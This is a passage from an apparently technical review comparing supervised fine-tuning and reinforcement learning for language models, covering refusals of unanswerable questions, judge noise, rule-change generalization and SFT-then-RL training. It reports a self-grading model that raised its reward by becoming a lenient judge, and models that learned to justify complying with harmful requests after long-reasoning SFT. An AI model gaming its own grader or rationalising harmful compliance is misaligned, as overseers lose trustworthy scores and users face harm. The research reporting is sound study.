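The evidence on whether RL encourages flawed reasoning is mixed. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite findings on both sides in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Yao and colleagues found that models may repeat flawed steps, or write reasoning that doesn't match their final answer, even as accuracy rises. Wen and colleagues found that RL's gains often look larger when an answer counts only if its reasoning is also valid.

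These findings are compatible because a model's reasoning can improve on average while some faulty patterns persist. The letter-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, in which GRPO increasingly favoured valid shortcuts, supports the more favourable view. But in that task, an invalid shortcut presumably often led to the wrong final letter. Training would discourage a wrong assumption less if it nearly always gave the right answer. Inspecting the written reasoning may not reveal such an assumption either, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

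### Questions with no answer

Ordinary RL on mathematics never rewards a model for saying that a question cannot be answered, because every training problem has an answer. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess sometimes scores 1. Whenever some of the sampled answers are right, "I don't know" scores below average, so training makes it less likely.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four small open models. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After ordinary RL, all four models refused less often. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable problems from a separate set written by people fell from 30% to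 8%.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward refusing on those. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| | Ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on edited competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Refusals on unanswerable problems written by people | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
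| Accuracy on GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

The factual questions were nothing like the training problems, so the model had learned more than how to spot an edited competition problem. But the figures do not show how often it refused answerable factual questions, and a model that refused too readily would also score 99%. Some of the lost accuracy in mathematics may come from refusing solvable problems, and faulty training problems may have added to it. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample of o3-mini's edits by hand, about 13% had not made the problem properly unanswerable.

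The same remedy barely helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Its refusal rate on the edited problems rose from 0% to 1%, and it learned to refuse reliably only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Shi and colleagues do not isolate the reason. The model may have sampled refusals so rarely that the new reward had little to reinforce until training included many more unanswerable problems.

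Later results suggest that SFT, like RL, can make models refuse less often. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained by SFT on reasoning traces left 76 and an RL-trained version left 63. On the questions that all the models attempted, accuracy stayed at about 17%. This is not a direct replication, since these questions had answers and attempting more of them is not necessarily a fault. But it does show that SFT on demonstrations that always end in an answer can have much the same effect as RL with a reward that always requires one.

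The problem is not permanent either. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have presumably had a great deal of RL, and they rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems.

### Judges with the same intuition

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so a person or another model grades the answers. Wilson and colleagues prove that if this judge misgrades each answer independently with probability ε, the average update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2ε, provided that training does not divide by the spread of the scores. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction but is only 40% as large, so training is slower. If the judge is wrong 70% of the time, the multiplier is −0.4 and training goes backwards. Adding more judges with the same intuition would make the scores more consistent but not more accurate.

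The risk is greatest when a model grades itself. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote answers and then judged them against a checklist of what the instructions required. Training updated the same weights for both jobs, so the model could raise its reward either by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge. Within 400 steps, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can grade exactly, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

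Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge, which came to approve almost everything. They add that a model is likely to be overconfident about the answers it produces most easily, which is the danger on a counterintuitive task. However, their experiment measures only leniency, because instructions about format or keywords involve no shared misconception. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalising indiscriminate approval made self-grading more stable. Separate judges worked better than self-grading without these measures, with gains of up to 11.1 points on IFEval.

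Self-grading can also work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In a test by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking a solution only takes arithmetic, so the model could catch mistakes it had made while searching. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, which can overturn common wrong ones. The car wash question has no comparable check, because rejecting "walk" requires noticing that the car must be at the car wash, which is what the model missed when it answered.

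Whether people would be better judges depends on the task. The adults whom Fascendini and colleagues tested did better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while the models did the opposite. So people could probably correct a model's habit of looking for tricks, but they would be less reliable at grading riddles that do have one. This is an inference from how well they answered the riddles, and judging a proposed solution may be easier than finding one.

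### What a correct reward can change

RL can still correct a model's wrong assumptions. A correct reward penalises an assumption every time it leads to a wrong answer, as long as the model also samples something better. Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 17.2% to 79.6% on counterfactual questions is the clearest example here, because learning the format alone brought it only to 21.6%. RL can also repair reasoning that the model learned from faulty demonstrations.

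The model probably had much of the ability before training. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model with correct rewards on only one or two randomly chosen puzzles, it scored between 36.8% and 56.8% on the counterfactual questions. So few puzzles are unlikely to have taught it to reason from false premises in general. More likely, they made it use an ability that it had rarely applied, and the full training set strengthened this effect.

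The reward also penalizes an assumption only when it causes errors during training. RL tends to stay close to the starting model in KL divergence, so an assumption that causes no errors on the training questions will probably survive. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. Shi and colleagues' ordinary reward was accurate on every problem it scored, but models trained with it stopped refusing unanswerable problems because none of the scored problems required a refusal.

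## Which method copes when the rules change

Training questions and test questions usually follow the same rules, so a model can score well on the test even if it relies on those rules never changing. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules between training and testing. RL improved the model's performance under the new rules, while SFT made it much worse. The paper's title became a common summary of how the two methods differ, but later experiments with better demonstrations and longer training have partly overturned it.

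### A card game and a walk through the city

In the first task, a card game, the model saw four cards and had to write an equation that used each card's number exactly once and equaled 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt stated the current rule both times. For example, with an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different equation, such as 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3.

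The second task was to follow written directions along real city streets. At each point the model chose to turn, walk forward or stop. During training it named its turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it had to use terms such as "left" and "slightly right". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta. They first gave it some SFT, because RL failed without it, and then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. Their comparison therefore covers only RL that follows SFT.

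During RL, a program checked each answer and reported whether it was right, and the model could try again. A correct equation earned 5 points. A legal equation with the wrong result lost 1 point, one that used a number not on the cards lost 2, and most other illegal equations lost 3. In the navigation task, a correct action earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, with a larger penalty for failing to recognise a landmark.

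Accuracy under the changed rules was as follows:

| Task | Before further training | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures count hands the model solved within the allowed number of tries. The navigation figures count correct single steps, and so are higher than the share of whole routes completed. If errors on different steps were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete a ten-step route 43% of the time, and one with 80.8% would complete it 12% of the time.

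SFT did more harm than RL did good in every row. In text navigation, the model could already handle "left" and "right" most of the time before the two methods diverged. RL kept that ability and improved it somewhat, whereas further SFT destroyed it. Much of the generalization in the title is therefore an existing ability that RL preserved, which fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL stays close to the starting model.

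RL's gain in the card game also depended on letting the model try again. With the same computing budget, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten tries, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. The SFT demonstrations showed only perfect first answers, so Chu and colleagues checked whether this explained the difference by training on examples that included earlier mistakes and the program's feedback. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself caused the drop, not the data.

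They also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. After training on black cards, the RL model's accuracy on red ones rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised success on a set of routes in nine cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That set had 18 routes, so the number completed went from 3 to 14 with RL and from 3 to 2 with SFT. The improvement from RL is large even on so small a test, but the apparent harm from SFT is a difference of one route.

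The image version of the card game is a poor test of SFT for another reason. SFT never learned the original task well there, and ten further runs with other settings all stayed below about 30%. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model learned mainly from the equation tokens, which are more numerous, and too little from the tokens that identify the cards.

### Better demonstrations

The demonstrations in the card game showed the cards, their values and a finished equation, but not the search for it. They also all used the same rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two features caused the failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In the Sokoban test, they renamed the moves. For example, the prompt might define "M" as right and "&" as down.

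The researchers first reproduced the failure with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy under the new rules typically rose briefly and then collapsed. To find out why, they built a test in which the prompt stated new rules but the program scored answers by the old ones. Llama scored 90% on this version of Sokoban and 68% on this version of the card game, but zero on both when the program applied the rules stated in the prompt. It could still play both games, but its answers no longer depended on the rules it was given.

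SFT gives a model no reason to read a sentence that is the same in every training prompt. If kings are always worth 10, reading the rule and ignoring it lead to the same prediction. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the rules. In Sokoban, each training example used four random words for the moves. In the card game, the face cards had several different sets of values, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. They separately tried demonstrations with worked solutions, and then combined the two changes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

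| Training | Original card rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Sokoban with renamed moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT with varied rules | 78% | 71% | 7% | 84% |
| SFT with worked solutions | 95% | 90% | 86% | 22% |
| SFT with both | 96% | 93% | 89% | 100% |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 93% | 80% | 80% | 55% |

Training on varied rules mattered most for the renamed moves, and it also largely fixed the failures when face cards were worth 5. It barely helped when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, the change Chu and colleagues used, but training on worked solutions fixed those failures too.

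The likely reason is that Chu and colleagues' test changed two things. The model had to apply a new rule and also calculate with numbers above 10, which were not in its training data. In Lin and colleagues' separate test with numbers from 14 to 19, SFT scored 2% when trained on answers alone, 3% with varied rules and 80% with worked solutions. A model that has to write the equation immediately may rely on combinations it has seen before, whereas one that writes out its working can try several. The original 3.4% for SFT therefore doesn't separate the effect of ignoring the rule from the effect of unfamiliar arithmetic.

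Lin and colleagues also tried to keep SFT close to the starting model by penalising either changes to the weights or the KL divergence. This improved on ordinary SFT but helped less than varying the rules did. It seems that staying close to the starting model preserves its tendency to read the prompt, whereas training on varied rules requires the model to read it.

These results refute the claim that SFT can't cope with changed rules, but they don't establish that it is better than RL. Lin and colleagues took the worked solutions from a different model, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. SFT therefore trained models to copy a procedure that RL had helped to produce. Lin and colleagues also report no RL run with varied rules, so the best SFT result had an advantage in its training data. Some RL runs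 were also weak. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on worked solutions. RL kept one clear lead, on five-card hands, where Llama scored 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

### Longer training

Worked solutions take longer to learn than short answers, and a test that comes too early can be misleading. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions with correct answers and went through the set eight times. They then tested the model on mathematics and on subjects it had not trained on. The table gives averages over three runs:

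| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| After 20 updates | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| After one pass (80 updates) | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| After eight passes (640 updates) | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

After one pass of SFT, scores had risen substantially in mathematics and modestly in programming and science, but had fallen in following instructions. This is close to the usual view that SFT improves only what it trains on. After eight passes, all four scores were above their starting points.

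During training, the average answer to the science questions grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 after 20 updates, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. On one geometry problem that Ren and colleagues describe, an early version of the model repeatedly detected that it was stuck but never changed its approach, and it ran out of space before giving an answer. The final version made an arithmetic error, found it by solving the problem a second way and corrected it. The model seems to have learned the form of long reasoning before it learned how to use it, much as models in other experiments learned an answer format before the task itself.

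Repetition mattered more than the number of different problems. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over 20,000 problems gave 46.8%. Too much training could also lower scores, but mainly under aggressive settings. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, scores eventually fell even in mathematics.

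The quality of the solutions made an even larger difference. On the programming test, the model scored 55.1% after training on the full solutions and 40.3% when Ren and colleagues removed the exploratory reasoning and kept only the final explanation. Training on short human-written solutions to the same problems, which often skipped steps, lowered the score to 20.4%, well below the model's score before training. Training on the number puzzle Countdown raised the programming score to 43.8% and the score on the 2024 AIME from 14.7% to 41.7%. The puzzle involves no advanced mathematics, so the model probably learned something about how to search for and check a solution.

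Weaker models gained much less from the same training. Qwen3-8B improved in mathematics and science, but its programming score rose only from 29.1% to 31.0%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, made little progress or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long. Size was not the only factor, since InternLM2.5, with 20 billion weights, started out weaker than Qwen3-14B and gained almost nothing on the AIME from training on Countdown.

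Training on the long solutions also made the models less safe. When Ren and colleagues gave three of them 300 harmful requests, the models complied much more often after this training. Training on the same mathematics without the exploratory reasoning reduced safety far less. Qwen3-14B's reasoning often included justifications for helping, such as that a request was for educational purposes. A search for typical phrases, which is a crude measure, found such justifications in 6.3% of its answers before training, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 67.3% after training on long ones.

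Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep trying until it found a way forward, and came to treat its own refusal as another obstacle. The same habit could be a problem on counterintuitive tasks where the correct answer is that no solution exists.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same questions, with the same starting model, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while the results on general abilities were mixed. This is weak evidence that SFT is the better method, because SFT trained on solutions from a stronger model and the two runs did not use equal computing power. They also did not change any rules. They measured whether training in one subject helps in another, which is a different ability from setting aside a familiar rule.

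### When the new rule is false

A false rule of arithmetic is a better test of a counterintuitive task than a king that counts as 13, because it contradicts nearly all the arithmetic in the model's training data rather than only a recently learned habit. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first looked at what ordinary test scores can reveal, then used false rules to test two models trained by RL.

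In that first experiment, they trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then compared the two copies on the test. They measured the gap as a share of the second copy's score:

gap = (score after training on test questions − score after training on training questions) ÷ score after training on test questions

Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, whether RL used the training questions or the test questions, so the gap was about zero. With SFT on worked solutions, it scored 42.0% after training on the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions, a relative gap of 35%. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps for RL with another algorithm, another model family and several other subjects. They conclude that a high score on unseen questions is no longer good evidence that an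 RL-trained model can generalize.

A likely reason is that SFT on the test questions gives the model answers to memorise, whereas RL gives it only scores. RL may therefore improve how the model works in general without teaching it much about any particular question.

The SFT side of the comparison is less reliable. The untrained 7-billion-weight model scored 68.8% on MATH, and SFT lowered that score even when it trained on the test questions. The learning rate was a fiftieth of the one Ren and colleagues used, with large batches and only five passes over the data, and these settings may have been a poor choice. The published figures may also contain an error. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, the scores for SFT on the test questions match those of the untrained models to two decimal places, for both model sizes.

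For the test with false rules, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite competition problems so that each included a rule contrary to fact. They counted an answer as correct only if it followed that rule. In one problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, and the task was to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under this rule the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2), or −6, and the answer is 3. The model used the ordinary order of operations and answered 1. In another problem, the rule was to find the number of divisors of 12 by adding two numbers that are normally multiplied. The model multiplied them and got 6 instead of 5.

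| Model after RL | Ordinary problems | Problems with false rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.2% | 36.0% |

Both models lost a little under half of their score. The worked examples show that at least some of the errors came from falling back on the familiar rule. Faulty questions probably account for only a small part of the drop, since three doctoral students checked 50 of them and judged about 95% to be solvable. The students did not check whether Gemini's own answers were right. An unfamiliar rule may also be harder to apply.

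Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure of models trained with RL, but they don't report how the untrained models or any SFT models did on the same problems, so their results don't show that RL caused it. If the untrained 7-billion-weight model had scored 30%, RL would have improved its ability to follow false rules by 11 points, but if it had scored 50%, RL would have made that ability worse. Where researchers did test models before training, as Wu and colleagues did on other counterfactual questions, the comparison favours RL.

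Chen and colleagues did include the untrained models in another test, which measured how far the benefits of RL extend. They trained the models on 2,000 similar mathematics problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The 7-billion-weight model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar, while the smaller model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75. The decline is steady in both models, but the losses amount to only two or three problems out of 80, so it is more certain that the benefit of RL faded than that RL did harm.

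### Inferring an explanation

Varied tasks and worked solutions do not always make SFT as good as RL, though the results so far might suggest they do. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample from abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that best accounts for some observations. A doctor reasons this way when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms.

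They built a training set of 1,920 examples from seven sources. Some asked the model to choose between explanations, and others asked it to supply a missing fact or work out a hidden rule from examples. One copy of each model trained by SFT on synthetic worked solutions to these tasks. Another trained with GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. Salimi and colleagues then tested both on 11 tasks that were not in the training set, including murder mysteries, medical questions and debugging. The figures are the average change from the untrained model, in percentage points:

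| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on worked solutions | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| RL on the same tasks | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| RL on general reasoning tasks | −0.80 | −1.73 |

RL beat SFT on all 11 tasks with the first model and on 9 of 11 with the second. But the averages depend heavily on the murder mysteries, where RL raised the second model's score from 26.4% to 56.4%. Without that task, the second model gained only about 1.1 points on average and the first gained 4.4, so the first model's improvement was broader.

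The last row of the table is a reason not to treat RL as the cause of generalization. RL on deductive and general reasoning tasks, with a similar number of examples and the same training budget, left both models slightly worse than before. The choice of tasks mattered more here than the choice between RL and SFT.

RL also benefited from varied training tasks. Salimi and colleagues' full method added rewards, scored by a larger model, for explaining all the evidence and for reasoning from the evidence to the explanation. It improved Qwen3-4B by 8.15 points when the training set included both choosing and producing explanations, and by 5.36 or 4.49 points when it included only one of these tasks. The extra rewards give the model more information than a check of the final answer does, so this version can't be compared fairly with SFT.

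### Why the results disagree

Varied rules and worked solutions are the best-supported explanations, because Lin and colleagues changed each separately while keeping the tasks and models the same. The two changes fixed different failures, since varied rules made the model use the prompt and worked solutions let it calculate with unfamiliar numbers. Together they were enough to remove the gap that Chu and colleagues had found on the card game.

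Training length explains less, because its effect depends on the demonstrations. More SFT on bare answers under a single rule made Lin and colleagues' models worse at following new rules, whereas Ren and colleagues' model, trained on long worked solutions, declined early and then improved with more SFT. Longer training would therefore probably not have prevented SFT from failing in Chu and colleagues' experiment, but stopping too early could explain why some studies of worked solutions found little benefit outside the subject of training.

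The strength of the starting model also matters, at least for learning from long solutions. This might help explain the abductive reasoning result, where SFT used varied tasks and worked solutions but the models were small. Poor synthetic solutions or too few examples could also explain it, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The abductive reasoning result is the main reason not to conclude that good data always makes the two methods equal.

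These factors apply most directly when the prompt states the new rule. In the card game and in Sokoban, the model had to follow an instruction it could already read, and RL did better than poorly designed SFT because it damaged that ability less. But no prompt mentioned the lender's hidden rule, and only the SFT demonstrations revealed it.

A false rule of mathematics falls between these cases because it is given in the prompt but conflicts strongly with the model's training. Yamin and colleagues found that SFT on 160 examples barely helped GPT-4o when a premise contradicted its prior knowledge. By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, a better attempt would use thousands of problems with many different false rules and worked solutions, mixed with ordinary problems so that the model does not learn to reject familiar mathematics in general. RL on the same problems would then be a fair comparison.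 None of these studies ran that experiment, so it is still unknown which method copes better with a false rule.

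## Supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning second

Developers can start with SFT and continue with RL. The argument for this order is that each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. RL can reinforce a right answer only if the model sometimes produces it and the scoring program can read it. A short SFT stage can make both conditions true. SFT usually shows the model one acceptable answer to each question and doesn't train on the model's own mistakes, while RL compares the model's answers with one another and reinforces the ones that work.

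### The lending rule in two stages

Sarı's invented lender sends every founder who once worked at Google or Facebook to manual review. Suppose such a founder runs a company with $20 million in revenue that is burning 93% of it. Ordinary financial reasoning leads to a rejection, so the right decision is counterintuitive. Sarı did not test SFT followed by RL, and every percentage in this table is an assumption made for illustration:

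| Share of the model's answers (assumed) | Before training | After a short SFT stage | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring program can read the answer | 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Manual review for a founder from Google | 0.1% | 20% | 98% |
| Manual review for a founder from Microsoft | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

Before training, about 0.05% of answers about the founder from Google are both right and readable, if the two are independent. At that rate, only one in 250 groups of eight answers would contain one that earns a reward. After the SFT stage, 83% of groups would.

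In the earlier two-answer calculation for the car wash, plain RL needs about 1,000 units of time to raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 50%, but only 6.5 units if it starts from 20%. SFT takes 5.8 units to reach 20%, so the two stages together take 12.3 units, while SFT alone would reach 50% in 7.9. Starting with SFT therefore saves time, but switching to RL afterwards does not.

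The founder from Microsoft provides a better reason. The lender's rules require rejecting this application, but the model has learned a looser rule from the demonstrations, about large technology companies in general. RL weakens that rule by rewarding rejection here and giving no reward for manual review. A demonstration of the right decision would also help, but RL needs only a program that checks decisions, so it can use applications without worked answers. It also acts on the mistakes the model is currently making. Neither method would help if training included no founders from Microsoft or a similar company. The looser rule would then not reduce the model's reward and would probably survive.

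### InstructGPT and the cold start

OpenAI used this order to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. People wrote demonstrations for SFT and then ranked the fine-tuned model's answers. OpenAI used these rankings as preference data for RL from human feedback.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. It trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a very large base model. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek ran SFT on a few thousand long reasoning traces before applying RL, a stage it called a cold start.

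Chu and colleagues cite this work to support the view that RL does not need SFT, while *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) cites it to support the view that a cold start is necessary. DeepSeek's two models give each view some support. R1-Zero presumably produced enough readable right answers at the start for RL to work, but many smaller models do not.

### Where RL alone stalled

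Llama-3.2-Vision-11B was one of those models. In the card game that Chu and colleagues used, the model had to list the cards, their values and an equation in a fixed format. Without SFT, it wrote long, rambling replies from which the scoring program could not extract an equation, so even a correct equation would have earned no reward. Every RL run that started without SFT failed to improve.

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) faced both problems at once in *Cell-o1*. Each of their puzzles contains 8 to 15 human cells, described by their most active genes, and the same number of cell types in random order. The model has to match every cell to its type. A fully correct answer earned 1, an answer with any mistake earned 0, and an answer in the wrong format earned −1. Even with eight cells, a random match has only a 1 in 40,320 chance of being fully correct.

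RL without SFT stalled on formatting errors and wrong matches, and the answers became much longer. The format cannot have been the only obstacle, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, used the right format in 94% of its answers and identified 14% of the cells but did not fully solve any of the 1,095 test puzzles. With this reward, a model can learn the format from a group that includes both readable and unreadable answers. But if every readable answer contains a mistake, the model learns nothing from the group about identifying cells.

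For the cold start, Fang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 attempt 10,155 puzzles eight times each, and they kept 3,912 fully correct solutions as demonstrations. After SFT and RL, their model solved 32.9% of the test puzzles, compared with 19.0% for o1. How much RL added is less clear, because the main comparison does not include a model that had SFT on o1's solutions but no RL. SFT on answers without reasoning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 24.8% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 29.7%.

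Some models can go straight to RL. The model in *Do models say what they learn?* learned its arbitrary rule about loan applicants from rewards. But it was a chat model, so earlier training had presumably taught it to give readable answers. In such cases, "RL without SFT" means RL without SFT on the task itself.

### Demonstrations with wrong answers

If SFT mainly makes answers readable, the demonstrations may not need to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026). They used OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with one billion weights, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

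They first read wrong answers from a lightly trained version of the model and found six common kinds of error: slips in arithmetic, invented numbers, wrong operations, numbers used in the wrong place, extra steps and missing steps. A program then inserted these errors into correct worked solutions. In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students also have black hair, and six students have both. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12, then multiplies by 3 and divides by 2 to get 18 students in the class. The version with a missing step leaves out the division by 2 and gets 36.

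Misra and colleagues put the error in either the first or the last equation and made the working, the final answer, or both wrong. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the demonstrations, in steps of ten percentage points. With six kinds of error, this produced 360 corrupted training sets, plus one that was entirely correct. They trained a copy of the model on each set and then trained every copy with GRPO, using correct rewards.

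They also tried much smaller sets of 8 to 256 simple sums, which showed the model little more than the layout of an answer. Some of these sets were correct and some were nonsense. One demonstration, for example, gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. The main results count a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right:

| First stage | Solved after RL |
|---|---|
| No SFT | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
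| Fully corrupted GSM8K solutions (average) | About 60% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30% |

The average score after SFT was 43.61% with correct solutions and 13.80% with fully corrupted ones. RL removed nearly all of this difference. The worst of the 360 corrupted sets gave a score of almost zero after SFT, but after RL no model scored more than 1.83 points below the one that had started with correct solutions.

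A recovery from almost zero is surprising, because RL reinforces rare answers slowly. The worst model after SFT scored 0.04% with two attempts, which implies that about one answer in 5,000 was right. RL sampled eight answers at each of 40,000 steps, so even at that rate it would have found about 60 right ones. The model may also have had little to relearn. On average, the most harmful demonstrations had correct working and a wrong final answer. A model trained on them might still have calculated correctly and only needed to stop changing the result at the end. The same error would have spoiled every answer, so correcting it on a few questions would have helped on all of them.

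It is harder to explain why training on wrong sums led to results eight points better than training on correct ones. False arithmetic is unlikely to be more useful for training, so the gap suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. But nearly all the other sets of sums, right or wrong, also led to better results than any of the 361 sets of full solutions, so the advantage of short, simple demonstrations is probably real. Misra and colleagues suspect that longer training on detailed solutions left the model less free to explore.

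The study used only one small model, and its scoring counted a correct number as wrong if it lacked the required marker in front, so part of the low score without SFT may reflect poor formatting. The gaps also shrink with more attempts. The model trained by RL alone could solve most of the problems, but not reliably. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1%, less than ten points behind the best alternatives.

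The most important limit on applying these results to counterintuitive tasks is that the model could already do some of this arithmetic, solving 22% of the problems on a single try before any training. SFT then taught it a bad habit, and RL restored the earlier ability. On the lending rule, the model's original tendency is wrong, and there is no earlier ability to restore. Eight applications without a former Google or Facebook employee could teach the model to name one of the four decisions readably, but they would not make manual review more likely for the founders who need it. The results therefore strongly support using SFT to make answers readable, but they do not show that wrong demonstrations can make a rare right answer common enough to sample.

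*Dissecting Post-Training* found a similar division between SFT and RL in a quite different task, converting images of documents into text. SFT was better at teaching layout and formatting rules, while RL was better at improving the words, tables and formulas themselves.

### When the first stage goes too far

Developers often pick the model with the best score after SFT for RL. To test whether that is a good choice, Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using SFT and then GRPO, and measured the results on seven mathematics tests.

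More passes over the same demonstrations often raised the score after SFT without raising the score after RL. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, the SFT score rose for up to four passes, but the score after RL stopped improving after two. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT raised the score well above where it started, but the score after RL got worse as SFT continued. Similarly, models trained on only the shortest demonstrations learned from them quickly but scored lower after RL than models trained on a random selection.

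Two models with the same score can differ in how much they can learn from RL. Suppose one model solves each problem in 40% of attempts, while another always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 40% with a single try per problem, but with 64 tries the first solves practically every problem and the second still solves 40%. RL can reinforce the first model's correct answers on every problem. The second model's answers to any given problem are either all right or all wrong, so there are no better answers for RL to reinforce.

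This is why Kang and colleagues tried pass@64 as a predictor. They compared the ranking of models before RL with their ranking afterwards, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.78 for ordinary SFT scores and between 0.92 and 0.98 for pass@64. Loss on held-out demonstrations also predicted the later ranking well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.94, but it works only for models trained on the same kind of demonstrations.

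SFT scores were therefore an imperfect but useful guide to performance after RL in these experiments. Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores before and after RL, but their final GSM8K scores hardly differed between training sets, so there was little variation to predict. They had mostly damaged the models in a way that RL could repair, whereas Kang and colleagues varied how much and what kind of correct material the models saw.

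Another way to limit the harm is to change SFT itself. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, give each token of a demonstration more weight if the starting model already considered it plausible. They compared their method with ordinary SFT and with DFT, an earlier method that takes the weights from the model as it changes during training. DFT tends to reinforce whatever the model already prefers, and its answers become less varied. These are the averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B-Base:

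| First stage | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% |
| PriFT, best version | 39.2% | 47.7% |

Ordinary SFT was 13 points behind DFT before RL and three points ahead afterwards, so choosing between them by their scores before RL would have been a mistake. PriFT was best at both stages. The experiment does not show that RL needed any of these SFT stages, because it did not test RL directly on the base model, which scored 29.9% before training.

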